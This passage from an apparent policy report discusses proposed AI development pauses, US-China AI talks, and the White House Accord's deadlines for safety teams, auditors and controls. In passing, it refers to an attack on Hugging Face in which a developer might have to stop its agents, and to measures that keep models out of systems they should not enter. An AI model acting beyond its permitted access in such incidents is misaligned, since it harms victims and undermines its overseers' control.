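David Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier and do not need anyone's permission to slow down. He said he would support a slowdown if their unreleased models were genuinely frightening, but told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. The index scores partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic could have delayed the frontier by perhaps four to eight months by halting together, without a treaty or a new law. His argument is weaker for a single company acting alone, which would give up its lead for a delay of a few weeks.

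A joint halt would also be unstable. Each company would gain by restarting first, and both would know that Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were catching up. The two companies might have to show that agreeing to hold back products did not break competition law.

Other critics questioned why the companies wanted to slow down. The AI researcher Eli David suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to save money on training new models before the losses in their stock-market filings became public. Gary McGraw, who runs the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, thought the companies had engineered their tests badly and should disclose more about their models and training data. He doubted that evaluators working inside a company could stay independent.

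Halting development to save money delays it as much as halting it for safety. The motive matters more for how long the halt lasts, since a company that paused to cut costs would have less reason to stay paused once investors offered more money.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and argued that companies should develop it in the open if they want it to be safe. Openness lets outsiders find faults, but it also helps rivals catch up, which shortens the delay that any halt can achieve. A slowdown would make the chips Nvidia sells less valuable. Huang also has political support. Lau and her colleagues report that he resigned during a scandal on 12 November 2026, and that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied its board.

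### What the United States and China have agreed

The U.S. and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, after a break that began in 2024 (IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*). In September they agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold a regular dialogue. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

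Before Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

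In its account of the meeting between Xi and Trump, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

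None of this limits training. A working incident channel could still be useful in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, when a victim in one country might need a developer in the other to stop its agents. But neither government would learn from it how many chips the other had or how they were being used. Barnett suggests that the two governments begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres and information about their most capable internal models. The governments have not announced either step.

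Both governments still treat AI as a contest. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing objected to the new chip restrictions, which came three days before the summit. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, but said that people had to watch it carefully. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

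### What the White House accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. According to IANS, under the one-page document each company should have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal obligations.

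The companies and officials met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to do the following:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for keeping models out of computer systems they should not enter |
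| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

By early December, the accord had produced a timetable. If the companies keep to it, the controls might make another attack like the one on Hugging Face less likely. They could also slow a developer slightly, as OpenAI's new monitoring probably does. But the accord does not require anyone to delay or shrink a training run.

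The accord may eventually have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that voluntary commitments can shape what people come to regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. A court could then treat a company's lack of an auditor as a sign of carelessness. That would encourage safer development but would not limit its pace.

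Congress could order a pause. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party won majorities in both houses that month and will take control in January 2027, but Lau and her colleagues write that it is still unclear what form the party's work on AI will take. Trump could veto a pause. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, but the Democrats will have about 259 and 56.
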